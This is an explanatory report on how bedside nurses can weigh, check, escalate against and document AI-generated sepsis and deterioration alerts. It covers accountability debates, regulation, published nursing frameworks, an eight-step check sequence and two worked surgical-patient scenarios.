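A white paper from ANA-New York (January 2026) describes the nurse as "the last line of defense," the person at the patient's side who makes the final decision about safety. Many nurses would take this as a compliment, but critics see it as a way to hold the nurse responsible for a system other people designed.

The bedside nurse didn't choose the model, set the alert threshold, write the protocol or decide how many patients each nurse would have that night. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work untested AI tools into their practice with no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They think AI also changes who holds power in a hospital, so checking whether a tool meets its technical benchmarks isn't enough. Susan, the fictional nurse in their report, spends a week looking for someone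 on staff who can override the scheduling software. She can't find anyone, so she works a shift she had asked not to work.

Bonnie Castillo, a longtime leader of National Nurses United, also objected in a statement to the US Senate that opaque algorithms were making clinical and employment decisions with no requirement for external validation. If no one had to test a tool before nurses started using it, they are in effect testing it during their shifts.

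The critics can also cite evidence of automation bias. In the Ohio State experiment, participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was misleading, even in cases they handled easily without the prediction. A hospital that expects the nurse to catch the model's errors is relying on something people do badly, particularly when they are busy. El Arab and colleagues argue more generally that putting a nurse at the end of a workflow doesn't show that the nurse's review was informed, timely or independent, or that the nurse could have intervened.

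Blaming the nurse can also leave the cause in place. Suppose nobody charts that a patient is on oxygen, so the software defaults to room air and no alert fires as the patient deteriorates. If the hospital investigates and only reminds staff to chart oxygen promptly, the software will still default to room air the next time someone doesn't. The hospital and the developer could fix this for every patient, but they have less reason to if the incident is recorded as a nursing error.

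In autumn 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These contract terms settle who pays if a patient sues, so a hospital can end up covering a vendor's mistake. The AMA's argument applies at least as strongly to nurses, who usually have less say than physicians over what a hospital buys.

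Little research examines what happens to people after an AI error. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on AI agents and related systems in nursing, published up to September 2026, and found no empirical evaluation of accountability or of redress for people harmed. Only 13 of the reports clearly described systems that met all the review's criteria for an agent, and only two of those tested nurses working live with AI. The review covered software that carries out several steps toward a goal, so it may have missed research on ordinary sepsis alerts. Its finding doesn't show that nurses are taking the blame, but it does mean hospitals lack evidence that having a nurse in the loop makes these systems accountable.

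The critics' argument is strong, but the nurse should still be at least partly answerable. Hart's objection carried weight because he was answerable for what he gave the patient. If responsibility lay entirely with the hospital and the developer, a charge nurse could reasonably have told him that the fluids were no longer his concern. Patients also need somebody in the room who is obliged to notice the catheter, which a developer or hospital executive can't do from elsewhere.

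A fairer approach is to hold nurses responsible for what they could have discovered and done with the access, time and authority they had. A nurse can look at the patient, repeat a doubtful reading, call a prescriber and report a tool that keeps misfiring. A nurse who had time to do these things and didn't should answer for it. But a nurse can't know that the software treats a blank oxygen field as room air unless somebody has explained it, and can't change an alert threshold that is wrong for the unit. The developer and the hospital are responsible for those failures. A nurse with eight patients who reached the bedside 40 minutes late falls between these cases, and the hospital's staffing decisions should count heavily in that nurse's favor.

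### What the law requires of the tool and the hospital

US rules on what developers must disclose are about to get weaker. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information, often called an AI "model card," about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and how it was externally validated.

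On October 26, 2026, the federal health technology office, ONC, finalized a rule that removes the model card requirement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on December 28 and also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software companies. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule removes 14, but it keeps the plan to drop the model cards.

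ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance was expensive, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first reason is surely true, since a nurse has no time to read about training data while a patient's blood pressure is falling. But most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital teams that buy and monitor these tools. From December 28, if a nurse asks the informatics team how often an alert is right, the team may have the answer only if the hospital's contract requires the vendor to supply it.

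The FDA doesn't review every alert. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software isn't a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they needn't rely mainly on the software. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the main federal protection left is the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a decision support tool discriminates against patients. The American Academy of Nursing considers the rule's enforcement unclear and says many organizations lack the expertise to audit their tools for bias.

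According to the academy, all 50 states considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 of them adopted about 100 measures. Oregon barred software from using nursing titles, and Utah requires licensed professionals to tell patients when they use generative AI. Neither measure addresses whether a nurse may override a sepsis alert. To find that out, a nurse has to check the state's nurse practice act and the hospital's own policy.

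The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. These duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in late 2026. When they do, a hospital that leaves a nurse to oversee an alert without the authority to question it will struggle to show that it has complied.

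### What hospitals and developers owe the nurse

If a hospital wants nurses to answer for how they respond to an alert, it has to give them a reasonable chance of responding well. An alert should show the readings that raised the score and when each was taken, so that a nurse can check them at the bedside. The developer has to build this display, and the hospital has to buy it and keep it switched on. The hospital should also tell staff about the software's known quirks, such as how it treats blank fields.

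The ANA's Think Tank wants AI literacy to become a core competence for every registered nurse. General AI courses haven't clearly protected clinicians from bad advice, so hospitals would do better to start with training on the specific tool. Before it goes live, nurses on the unit should know what it predicts, how often its alerts have been correct on that unit, how long an alert stays muted and whom to call when they disagree with one. Alberta's college similarly expects nurses to know most about the tools that directly affect their daily work.

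Nurses also need time to check the patient. If each of the 188 flagged patients at Michigan needed a ten-minute assessment, nurses would spend about 31 hours on them for every 1,000 encounters, or 75 minutes for each patient with sepsis. That time may well be justified for a disease that kills so many people, but a hospital that adds alerts without adding staff takes it from other patients. The American Academy of Nursing warns that alert systems can shift unseen work onto nurses, and it wants hospitals to assess the effect on workflow before they introduce a tool. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the group that includes the ANA, discusses this added work in an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). Bedside nurses are well placed to say how long an alert takes to handle, so hospitals should ask them before choosing a threshold.

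The right to override has to work in practice. In a survey covered by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions of outcomes and risks said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Hospitals have a good reason not to let people edit a score, because nobody could then measure the model's accuracy. But nurses need somewhere to record that they disagree and why. They also need a written policy that lets them hold a step they believe is dangerous while they call a prescriber, and the prescriber has to be reachable at night. A hospital can't rely on a physician overhearing the dispute by chance, as happened in Hart's case.

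Hospitals should record overrides and what happened to the patients afterward, including the ones who did well. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which software screens requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay, shows why. Nonalgorithmic reports that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Without a record, nobody could have known how often clinicians reversed the software's decisions. A ward's override log could similarly show that an alert keeps misfiring after surgery, or that nurses keep dismissing alerts that turn out to be right.

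Nurses will give honest reasons only if they trust the hospital not to use the log against them. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their behavior was being tracked. If managers rank nurses by how often they override alerts, nurses can improve their ranking by complying with alerts they believe are wrong, and the log will then make the tool look better than it is.

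A nurse who reports a faulty tool needs protection too, because the Code makes raising such problems a duty. Traci Tamiko Eto, who joined the Mayo Clinic in 2023 to help build safeguards for its AI, alleges in a lawsuit that the clinic demoted and then fired her for raising concerns, according to The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*. She also alleges that the team behind an AI assistant deleted unflattering test results. No court has tested these allegations yet, and Mayo says it is committed to responsible AI. Eto isn't a bedside nurse, but a nurse who reads about her case may be afraid to report a bad alert. A hospital can reduce that fear by promising in writing to protect people who report problems, and by telling them what it did about the alert.

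## A sequence of checks from alert to action

A nurse often has only minutes to choose a response to an alert and is accountable for that choice. The nurse can act quickly and still use judgment if the checks on each alert are proportionate to the patient's urgency and the harm a wrong action could do. Going to the bedside harms nobody, so nothing should delay it. Giving a large volume of fluid can do harm, so the nurse should ask a few questions first, as long as they don't take longer than the patient can wait.

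Guidelines already time antibiotics in this way. The three-hour limit from Prescott and colleagues applies only to "possible" sepsis without shock, when another diagnosis is also likely. For "probable" sepsis, meaning sepsis is the most likely diagnosis, they recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, even without shock. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, lets clinicians consider waiting up to six hours when a patient is at low risk. Its *Managing suspected sepsis* sets a limit of one hour for patients at high risk. Prescott's panel rated the evidence for its time limits as very uncertain, so the difference between three hours and six is partly a matter of judgment.

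The weakness of this approach is that the nurse must judge the urgency before deciding how much to check, and may get it wrong. A fixed protocol doesn't depend on that judgment, which is an advantage on a night when most of the staff are new. A nurse who is unsure is safest treating the alert as urgent and calling someone. A mistake then wastes some of a colleague's time rather than depriving the patient of treatment.

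Hospitals can also make a second opinion part of the process. Prescott and colleagues suggest a "sepsis huddle," in which a team meets at the bedside after a positive screen to speed up diagnosis and treatment. Some studies have found fewer deaths or faster antibiotics with huddles, while others have found no difference. But a huddle spares the nurse from weighing the alert alone and brings in somebody who can change the orders.

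### Published aids for nurses

NAVIGATE-AI is the published aid closest to a bedside tool. In *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 publications and condensed them into seven reminders. The most useful one during a shift is to ask whether the AI's output agrees with the nurse's own assessment. Others include checking recommendations against current guidelines, keeping human oversight, and asking whether anyone has validated the tool on similar patients.

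The researchers then asked 31 nurses and other health professionals, 24 of them in Jordan, to rate how relevant each reminder was on a four-point scale. Each reminder's score was the share of raters who gave it a 3 or 4. The average score was 0.78, below the researchers' target of 0.90. Human oversight scored highest (0.94), and understanding a tool's limits and biases scored lowest (0.68). Among the 18 raters with expertise in AI or nursing informatics, the average was slightly lower, at 0.75.

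Most raters (25 of 31) still considered the aid suitable for the bedside. But these are opinions about a list of principles, and nobody has tested whether nurses can use NAVIGATE-AI on a busy ward or whether it helps patients.

Its current name also doesn't help anyone remember its contents. The initials of the seven reminders spell NURSE-AI, but the researchers dropped that name after finding another publication that used it.

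NAVIGATE-AI tells nurses to override a recommendation when clinical signs contradict it. Such a contradiction is a reason to look further first, because a patient can look comfortable while a blood test shows that his kidneys are failing. A nurse also can't find out at 3 a.m. how a vendor validated its model, so training should cover that before the tool goes live.

*NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework mainly for educators and hospital managers. Under its safety domain, the closest of the five to bedside work, nurses confirm before using a tool that the hospital has approved it for the task, then check its output against guidelines, policies and the patient's data. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose that hospitals track how many AI recommendations nurses verify independently and how long it takes to deal with a reported hazard. The second measure seems more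 useful, because nurses can record a recommendation as verified without checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual, and nobody has tested it in practice.

*N.U.R.S.E.S. embracing artificial intelligence* (Hoelscher and Pugh, 2025) is a guide for nurse leaders. The letters of the acronym cover AI basics, strategic use, pitfalls, skills, ethics and shaping the future. A ward nurse with a new alert would find little in it to act on, apart from a warning that vital signs don't always reach the record in real time.

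Only NAVIGATE-AI focuses on the moment when a nurse reads a recommendation, and Alqaisi and colleagues say that its parts are not sequential steps. But a nurse facing an alert needs a sequence, because checking a laboratory result before looking at the patient could waste critical minutes.

### The sequence

The steps below combine these aids with sepsis guidelines and research on alerts. No trial has tested this combination, and it doesn't replace local policy or scope of practice.

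1. See the patient, and call for help at once if they are in danger. Danger signs include a patient who is hard to rouse, struggling to breathe, gray or mottled, or whose blood pressure has dropped sharply. The other checks can continue while help is on the way. Checking the monitor first, as one nurse told Sengul and colleagues she would, works when it is beside the bed, but a ward nurse who starts with the chart at the desk could leave a collapsing patient alone.

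2. Form a view before studying the score. The nurse can settle on a level of concern from 0 to 4, as nurses did at the Mayo Clinic, and give one reason for it. Misleading advice does less damage to a judgment that the nurse has already made.

3. Read what the alert predicts. A sepsis alert should prompt a search for infection, while a general deterioration alert could also mean bleeding, a blood clot or a failing heart. The nurse should also note when the alert fired, because a message opened an hour late describes an earlier patient.

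4. Confirm the patient's identity and the key inputs. The nurse compares the wristband with the name on the alert, then repeats by hand the readings that raised the score. If the tool doesn't list them, a full set of vital signs will do. An error here would undermine every later step, and it usually takes only a few minutes to find.

5. Look for missing context, such as the patient's usual values, home medicines, recent procedures, treatment already given and goals of care. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review, describes a checklist called TWED that suits this step. It prompts clinicians to look for a threat, ask what else the problem could be, check the evidence and consider what may be influencing their judgment. For a nurse, that influence might be three false alarms earlier in the same shift.

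6. Judge the recommended action separately from the risk. The nurse should ask whether the step would be safe for this patient if the alert is right, and what it would do if the alert is wrong. If the risk is real but the step is unsafe, the patient needs a different treatment, and soon.

7. Choose whether to act on the recommendation, act on part of it, escalate, or observe until a stated time. A nurse may do more than one of these, such as drawing blood while waiting for the physician. The time matters because nobody can be late for a plan to "keep an eye on him." If the nurse can't decide, the choice is to escalate.

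8. Record the findings and the reasons, and report faulty alerts. The next nurse can then see what has changed, and anyone who reviews the decision can see what the nurse knew when making it.

An alert doesn't automatically take priority. Another nurse in Sengul's focus groups worried that AI could draw her attention to something minor while a patient with borderline oxygen or blood pressure was getting worse. A nurse who is already with an unstable patient should ask a colleague to assess the flagged patient, and say that nobody has done so yet.

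### How much checking is enough

Urgency shortens the check, and the risk of lasting harm lengthens it. The table applies this to common responses to an alert.

| Response | Harm if it is wrong | Check if the patient is stable | Check if the patient is getting worse quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the patient and repeat vital signs | A few minutes of the nurse's time | None needed first | None needed first |
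| Call the rapid response team | Less time for other patients | Finish the bedside assessment, then decide | None beyond seeing the danger |
| Draw blood for lactate and cultures | A needle stick, or a contaminated sample that leads to needless treatment | Identity, order or protocol, recent samples, any arm to avoid | The same, while help is coming |
| Give a first dose of antibiotics | Allergic reaction, other side effects, resistant bacteria | Identity, order, allergies, earlier doses, and whether the prescriber thinks infection is likely | Identity, order, allergies and earlier doses, without waiting for test results |
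| Give a large volume of fluid | Fluid in the lungs, which can be slow to remove | Identity, order, lungs, oxygen needs, heart and kidney disease, fluid already given | The same, in a minute or two, with the prescriber at the bedside if there is a warning sign |
| Check the patient less often because the score is low | Missed deterioration | Full assessment and comparison with earlier readings | Don't do it |

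Checks of identity and allergies stay the same however urgent the situation is, because they take seconds and a nurse can't undo a dose of penicillin given to an allergic patient. A nurse can leave a long search through old notes until the patient is safer.

The hardest decisions are urgent ones in which the treatment could do serious harm, such as giving fluid to a dialysis patient whose blood pressure is falling. Getting the prescriber to the bedside is better than a longer check by the nurse alone, because the patient doesn't have time to wait and the examination and decision can happen together.

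A nurse who skips the 2 a.m. vital signs because of a low score is acting on a prediction. The last row of the table covers this case, which is easy to overlook because a low score doesn't look like advice.

British hospitals already match the response to the risk with NEWS2, the updated National Early Warning Score. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), a patient who scores 0 needs vital signs checked at least every 12 hours. A patient who scores 1 to 4 needs them checked at least every four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether to do more. At 5 or above, the nurse checks at least hourly, tells the medical team immediately and asks for an urgent assessment. A single very abnormal reading, worth 3 points, also means hourly checks and a medical review. The college's *Chart 2* (2017) calls for an urgent or emergency response at 7 or more.

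A nurse can calculate NEWS2 by hand in about a minute and use it alongside an AI alert. The points show exactly which readings are abnormal. However, NEWS2 and the AI tool use many of the same vital signs, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

A decision to observe also lasts only until there is new information. NICE's *Rationale and impact* says staff should reassess a patient's sepsis risk with every new set of observations and after any unexpected change. If a nurse decides at noon to observe until 2 p.m., but the patient vomits and turns pale at 12:40, the noon decision no longer applies.

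### When the nurse is worried and the tool is silent

A nurse who is worried about a patient should call for help whether or not the tool has issued an alert, because the tool may have missed the patient. The nurse should call before investigating the software. Afterward, the nurse can enter the latest vital signs, fill in blank fields such as oxygen delivery, and find out whether someone has muted the alerts. These steps may produce an alert, which could help other staff see the problem. But a score that stays low isn't a reason to cancel the call.

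Under NICE guidance in England, a clinician can place a patient at least one risk level above the one NEWS2 gives. The clinician must have core skills in caring for acutely ill patients and be at or above the level of a doctor in the second year after qualifying. A ward nurse may not be able to make the change, but can bring in someone who can.

A specific observation is more persuasive than a general feeling. The nurse might say, "His score is low, but he was joking with me at noon and now he can't finish a sentence. Please come and see him." If the nurse can't describe what is wrong, it still helps to say, "I've looked after him for three days and something has changed," because the physician learns how well the nurse knows the patient.

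The physician may reply that the tool isn't flagging the patient. The nurse can answer that the tool's result isn't based on a bedside examination, and ask again for a review. If the physician still can't come, they should agree on when to recheck the patient and what would prompt a second call. For example, the nurse could repeat his vital signs in 15 minutes and call again if his breathing rate is above 24. The nurse can call sooner if he looks worse.

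### Raising a disagreement

Hospital staff often use the SBAR format (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) for urgent calls. It suits disagreements about alerts because the nurse has to state a request, which worried people sometimes forget to do.

A nurse who objects to the standard fluid volume for a dialysis patient could say:

- Situation: "This is Maya, the nurse for Mrs. Allen in bed 12. She has a sepsis alert, and her blood pressure is 92 over 50. The protocol calls for 2.1 liters of fluid. I'm holding it because I think that much could harm her, and I need you at the bedside now."
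- Background: "She's on dialysis, passes almost no urine and missed her last session. Her systolic pressure is usually around 150."
- Assessment: "She may well have sepsis. But I can hear crackles in both lungs, and she's gone from 2 to 5 liters of oxygen since noon. She's also 4 kilos over her target weight."
- Recommendation: "The rapid response team is coming, and I've drawn cultures and a lactate. Please order antibiotics, and tell me whether you want a smaller amount of fluid, a vasopressor or both."

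The nurse accepts that the patient may have sepsis, names the one step she is holding, and gives findings that the physician can check. "Are you sure about the fluids?" would be more polite, but a busy physician could answer "yes" without realizing that the nurse had found a problem.

If the physician tells her to give the fluid anyway without seeing the patient, she can repeat the concern once, more plainly: "Her oxygen needs have more than doubled, and I'm worried this will put her on a ventilator. I can't give it until someone has examined her." She should continue the rest of the patient's treatment.

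The nurse next calls the charge nurse and the physician's senior, such as the attending. If they don't resolve it, the nurse calls the nursing supervisor and then the medical leader on call. Titles differ between hospitals, so nurses should learn the names and numbers before they need them. Many hospitals let any staff member call the rapid response team directly, and a nurse whose patient is deteriorating shouldn't go through these other calls first.

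The nurse also needs to know how long to wait at each stage. The Royal College of Physicians' NEWS2 guidance describes a response in which a clinician assesses the patient within 30 minutes, and a senior clinician does so within 60 if there is no improvement. Those are sensible outer limits for a stable patient. For a patient with a blood pressure of 92 over 50, five minutes is long enough to wait for a reply before calling the next person.

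The guideline behind a protocol is often flexible, even if a colleague may say the protocol leaves no choice. For example, in *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025), NICE asks professionals to take its recommendations fully into account alongside each patient's needs and preferences, but says applying them isn't mandatory. The nurse can therefore reasonably ask a prescriber for an exception.

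Sometimes the nurse will be wrong. The physician may examine Mrs. Allen, find that her heart is underfilled despite the crackles, and order 250 milliliters of fluid. The nurse now has information she lacked when she objected. She and the physician can agree on a stopping point, such as any further rise in Mrs. Allen's oxygen needs, and the nurse can give the fluid while watching for it.

### Writing it down and reporting faults

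A useful note lets someone who wasn't there follow the decision. It should give the time of the alert, what the tool recommended, the time the nurse saw the patient, the findings, the action and the next check. If the nurse called someone, the Royal College of Physicians advises recording the time of the call, who responded, their grade, when they responded and what they planned. The plan should include the score at which staff should call again for that patient.

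The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta gives a sample chart entry for an AI tool that suggests a urinary tract infection. The nurse records the suggestion, notes that she compared it with her assessment, the patient's history and guidelines, and writes that she decided to consult a nurse practitioner about antibiotics. This shows who made the decision. But she writes only that the suggestion fits the patient's condition and leaves out the temperature, symptoms and urine result, so a nurse on the next shift couldn't tell from the entry whether the patient had improved.

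Most false alerts don't need an incident report, because a tool that works as intended still produces many of them. A faulty alert has a fixable cause, such as another patient's laboratory result, a field that defaults to the wrong value, or a recommendation for a drug the patient is allergic to. The nurse should report faulty alerts through the hospital's incident system even if nobody was harmed. The report should say which input or recommendation was wrong and what the correct one was.

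Failures to alert need reporting too. If a patient goes into septic shock without a warning, the informatics team can check whether the score was low, the alert was muted or the message went to the wrong phone. Alqaisi and colleagues recommend that managers track near misses, overrides and signs of alert fatigue, and that nurses have a way to report suspected malfunctions without fear of reprisal. Comparing reports may reveal a fault that would seem like chance in a single case.

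### A surgical patient with a fast pulse

In this invented example, a patient is a 66-year-old man who weighs 80 kilograms. Four days ago, surgeons removed part of his colon and joined the ends. At 2:10 p.m. a sepsis alert fires, and the tool lists his pulse of 118 as the main reason. It recommends a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics and 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram, or 2.4 liters.

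His nurse reaches him at 2:13. She looks at him and decides how worried she is before opening the details of the alert. His wristband matches. She counts his pulse herself and gets 118, with a regular rhythm. She then finds that he takes metoprolol, a beta blocker, twice a day at home, but nobody has given him any since the operation. The alert didn't include this. Stopping a beta blocker suddenly can make the heart race.

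The missed drug is a good explanation for a fast pulse, but whether it is enough depends on what else she finds. The table gives two possible sets of readings, with their NEWS2 points in brackets.

| Reading | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 118 (2) | 118 (2) |
| Breaths per minute | 16 (0) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation on room air | 97% (0) | 94% (1) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 142 (0) | 104 (1) |
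| Temperature | 37.2°C (0) | 38.2°C (1) |
| Alertness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Total | 2 | 7 |

In the first version, he is sitting up after lunch. His hands are warm, his abdomen is soft and he rates his pain at two out of ten. His blood pressure has not changed since this morning. The nurse has found no sign of infection or poor circulation, so she has good reason to hold the antibiotics and the fluid while she asks for advice.

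She still calls the surgical resident, because a fast pulse can be the earliest sign that the join in the bowel is leaking, and only a prescriber can restart the metoprolol. The resident examines the patient at 2:35 and agrees that infection looks unlikely. He orders an electrocardiogram, a blood count and a lactate, restarts the metoprolol, and plans to decide about antibiotics by 4 p.m., when the results should be back.

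The metoprolol makes the next few hours harder to interpret. It will slow his pulse whether or not he has a leak, so a pulse of 88 at 4 p.m. won't prove that he is well. The nurse therefore bases her triggers for another call on his breathing, temperature, blood pressure and abdomen. Her note reads:

> A sepsis alert fired at 2:10 p.m.; its main input was a pulse of 118. I saw the patient at 2:13 and checked the wristband. Pulse was 118 by hand and regular, BP 142/80, breathing 16, temp 37.2 and oxygen 97% on room air. The patient was alert, with warm hands, a soft abdomen and pain of 2/10. The patient takes metoprolol twice daily at home but has had none since surgery. I held antibiotics and fluid because I found no sign of infection or poor circulation. I called Dr. Shah at 2:20. He examined the patient at 2:35, ordered an ECG, blood count and lactate, and restarted metoprolol. He will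 decide on antibiotics by 4:00. The plan is to check vital signs and the abdomen every 30 minutes until then, and to call the surgeon if breathing is above 20, temp is above 38, systolic is below 120 or there is new abdominal pain, even if the pulse is normal.

In the second version, he is lying very still with his knees drawn up. He says the pain spread across his whole abdomen after lunch. His abdomen is rigid and his hands are cool. He has missed the same doses of metoprolol, but that can't explain a fever, fast breathing or a rigid abdomen. Missing a blood pressure drug also wouldn't make his systolic pressure fall from 142 this morning to 104.

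The nurse calls the rapid response team and the surgeon from the bedside. A NEWS2 of 7 supports an emergency response, but his abdominal findings alone would justify the call. While help is coming, she draws the cultures and lactate under the protocol and checks his allergies, so the antibiotics can start as soon as someone orders them. His lungs are clear and he has no heart or kidney disease, so she has no reason to object to the fluid. She will check his breathing and blood pressure as it runs.

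She also tells the team about the metoprolol, in case someone sees the missed doses and restarts the drug. The man may be going into shock, and metoprolol could lower his blood pressure further.

In this version the alert is probably right, but its list of treatments is incomplete. Antibiotics and fluid won't close a hole in the bowel. The Society of Critical Care Medicine advises a rapid search for any source of infection that needs a procedure, and suggests carrying out the procedure ideally within six hours of the diagnosis. A nurse who completed every recommended step and didn't call the surgeon would have followed the protocol and left the leak untreated. Her note reads:

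> 2:10 p.m.: sepsis alert, based mainly on pulse of 118. Saw patient at 2:13 and checked wristband. Pulse 118 by hand, BP 104/62 (142/80 this morning), breathing 24, temp 38.2, oxygen 94% on room air. Patient alert, hands cool, abdomen rigid, new pain across whole abdomen, 9/10. Lungs clear. Called rapid response at 2:15 and Dr. Shah at 2:16 about possible bowel leak with sepsis. Drew cultures and lactate at 2:20. Team arrived at 2:21 and ordered antibiotics and fluid. Dr. Shah at bedside at 2:30, arranging urgent scan and operating room. Started antibiotics at 2:32 and fluid at 2:34. Told team patient has had no metoprolol since surgery; team is holding it. Vital signs every 5 minutes.

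The alert wasn't faulty in either version, because the pulse was real and the tool reported it correctly. But in both versions the nurse should file an incident report about the metoprolol, because the patient went four days without one of his regular drugs and nobody noticed until his pulse set off a sepsis alert.
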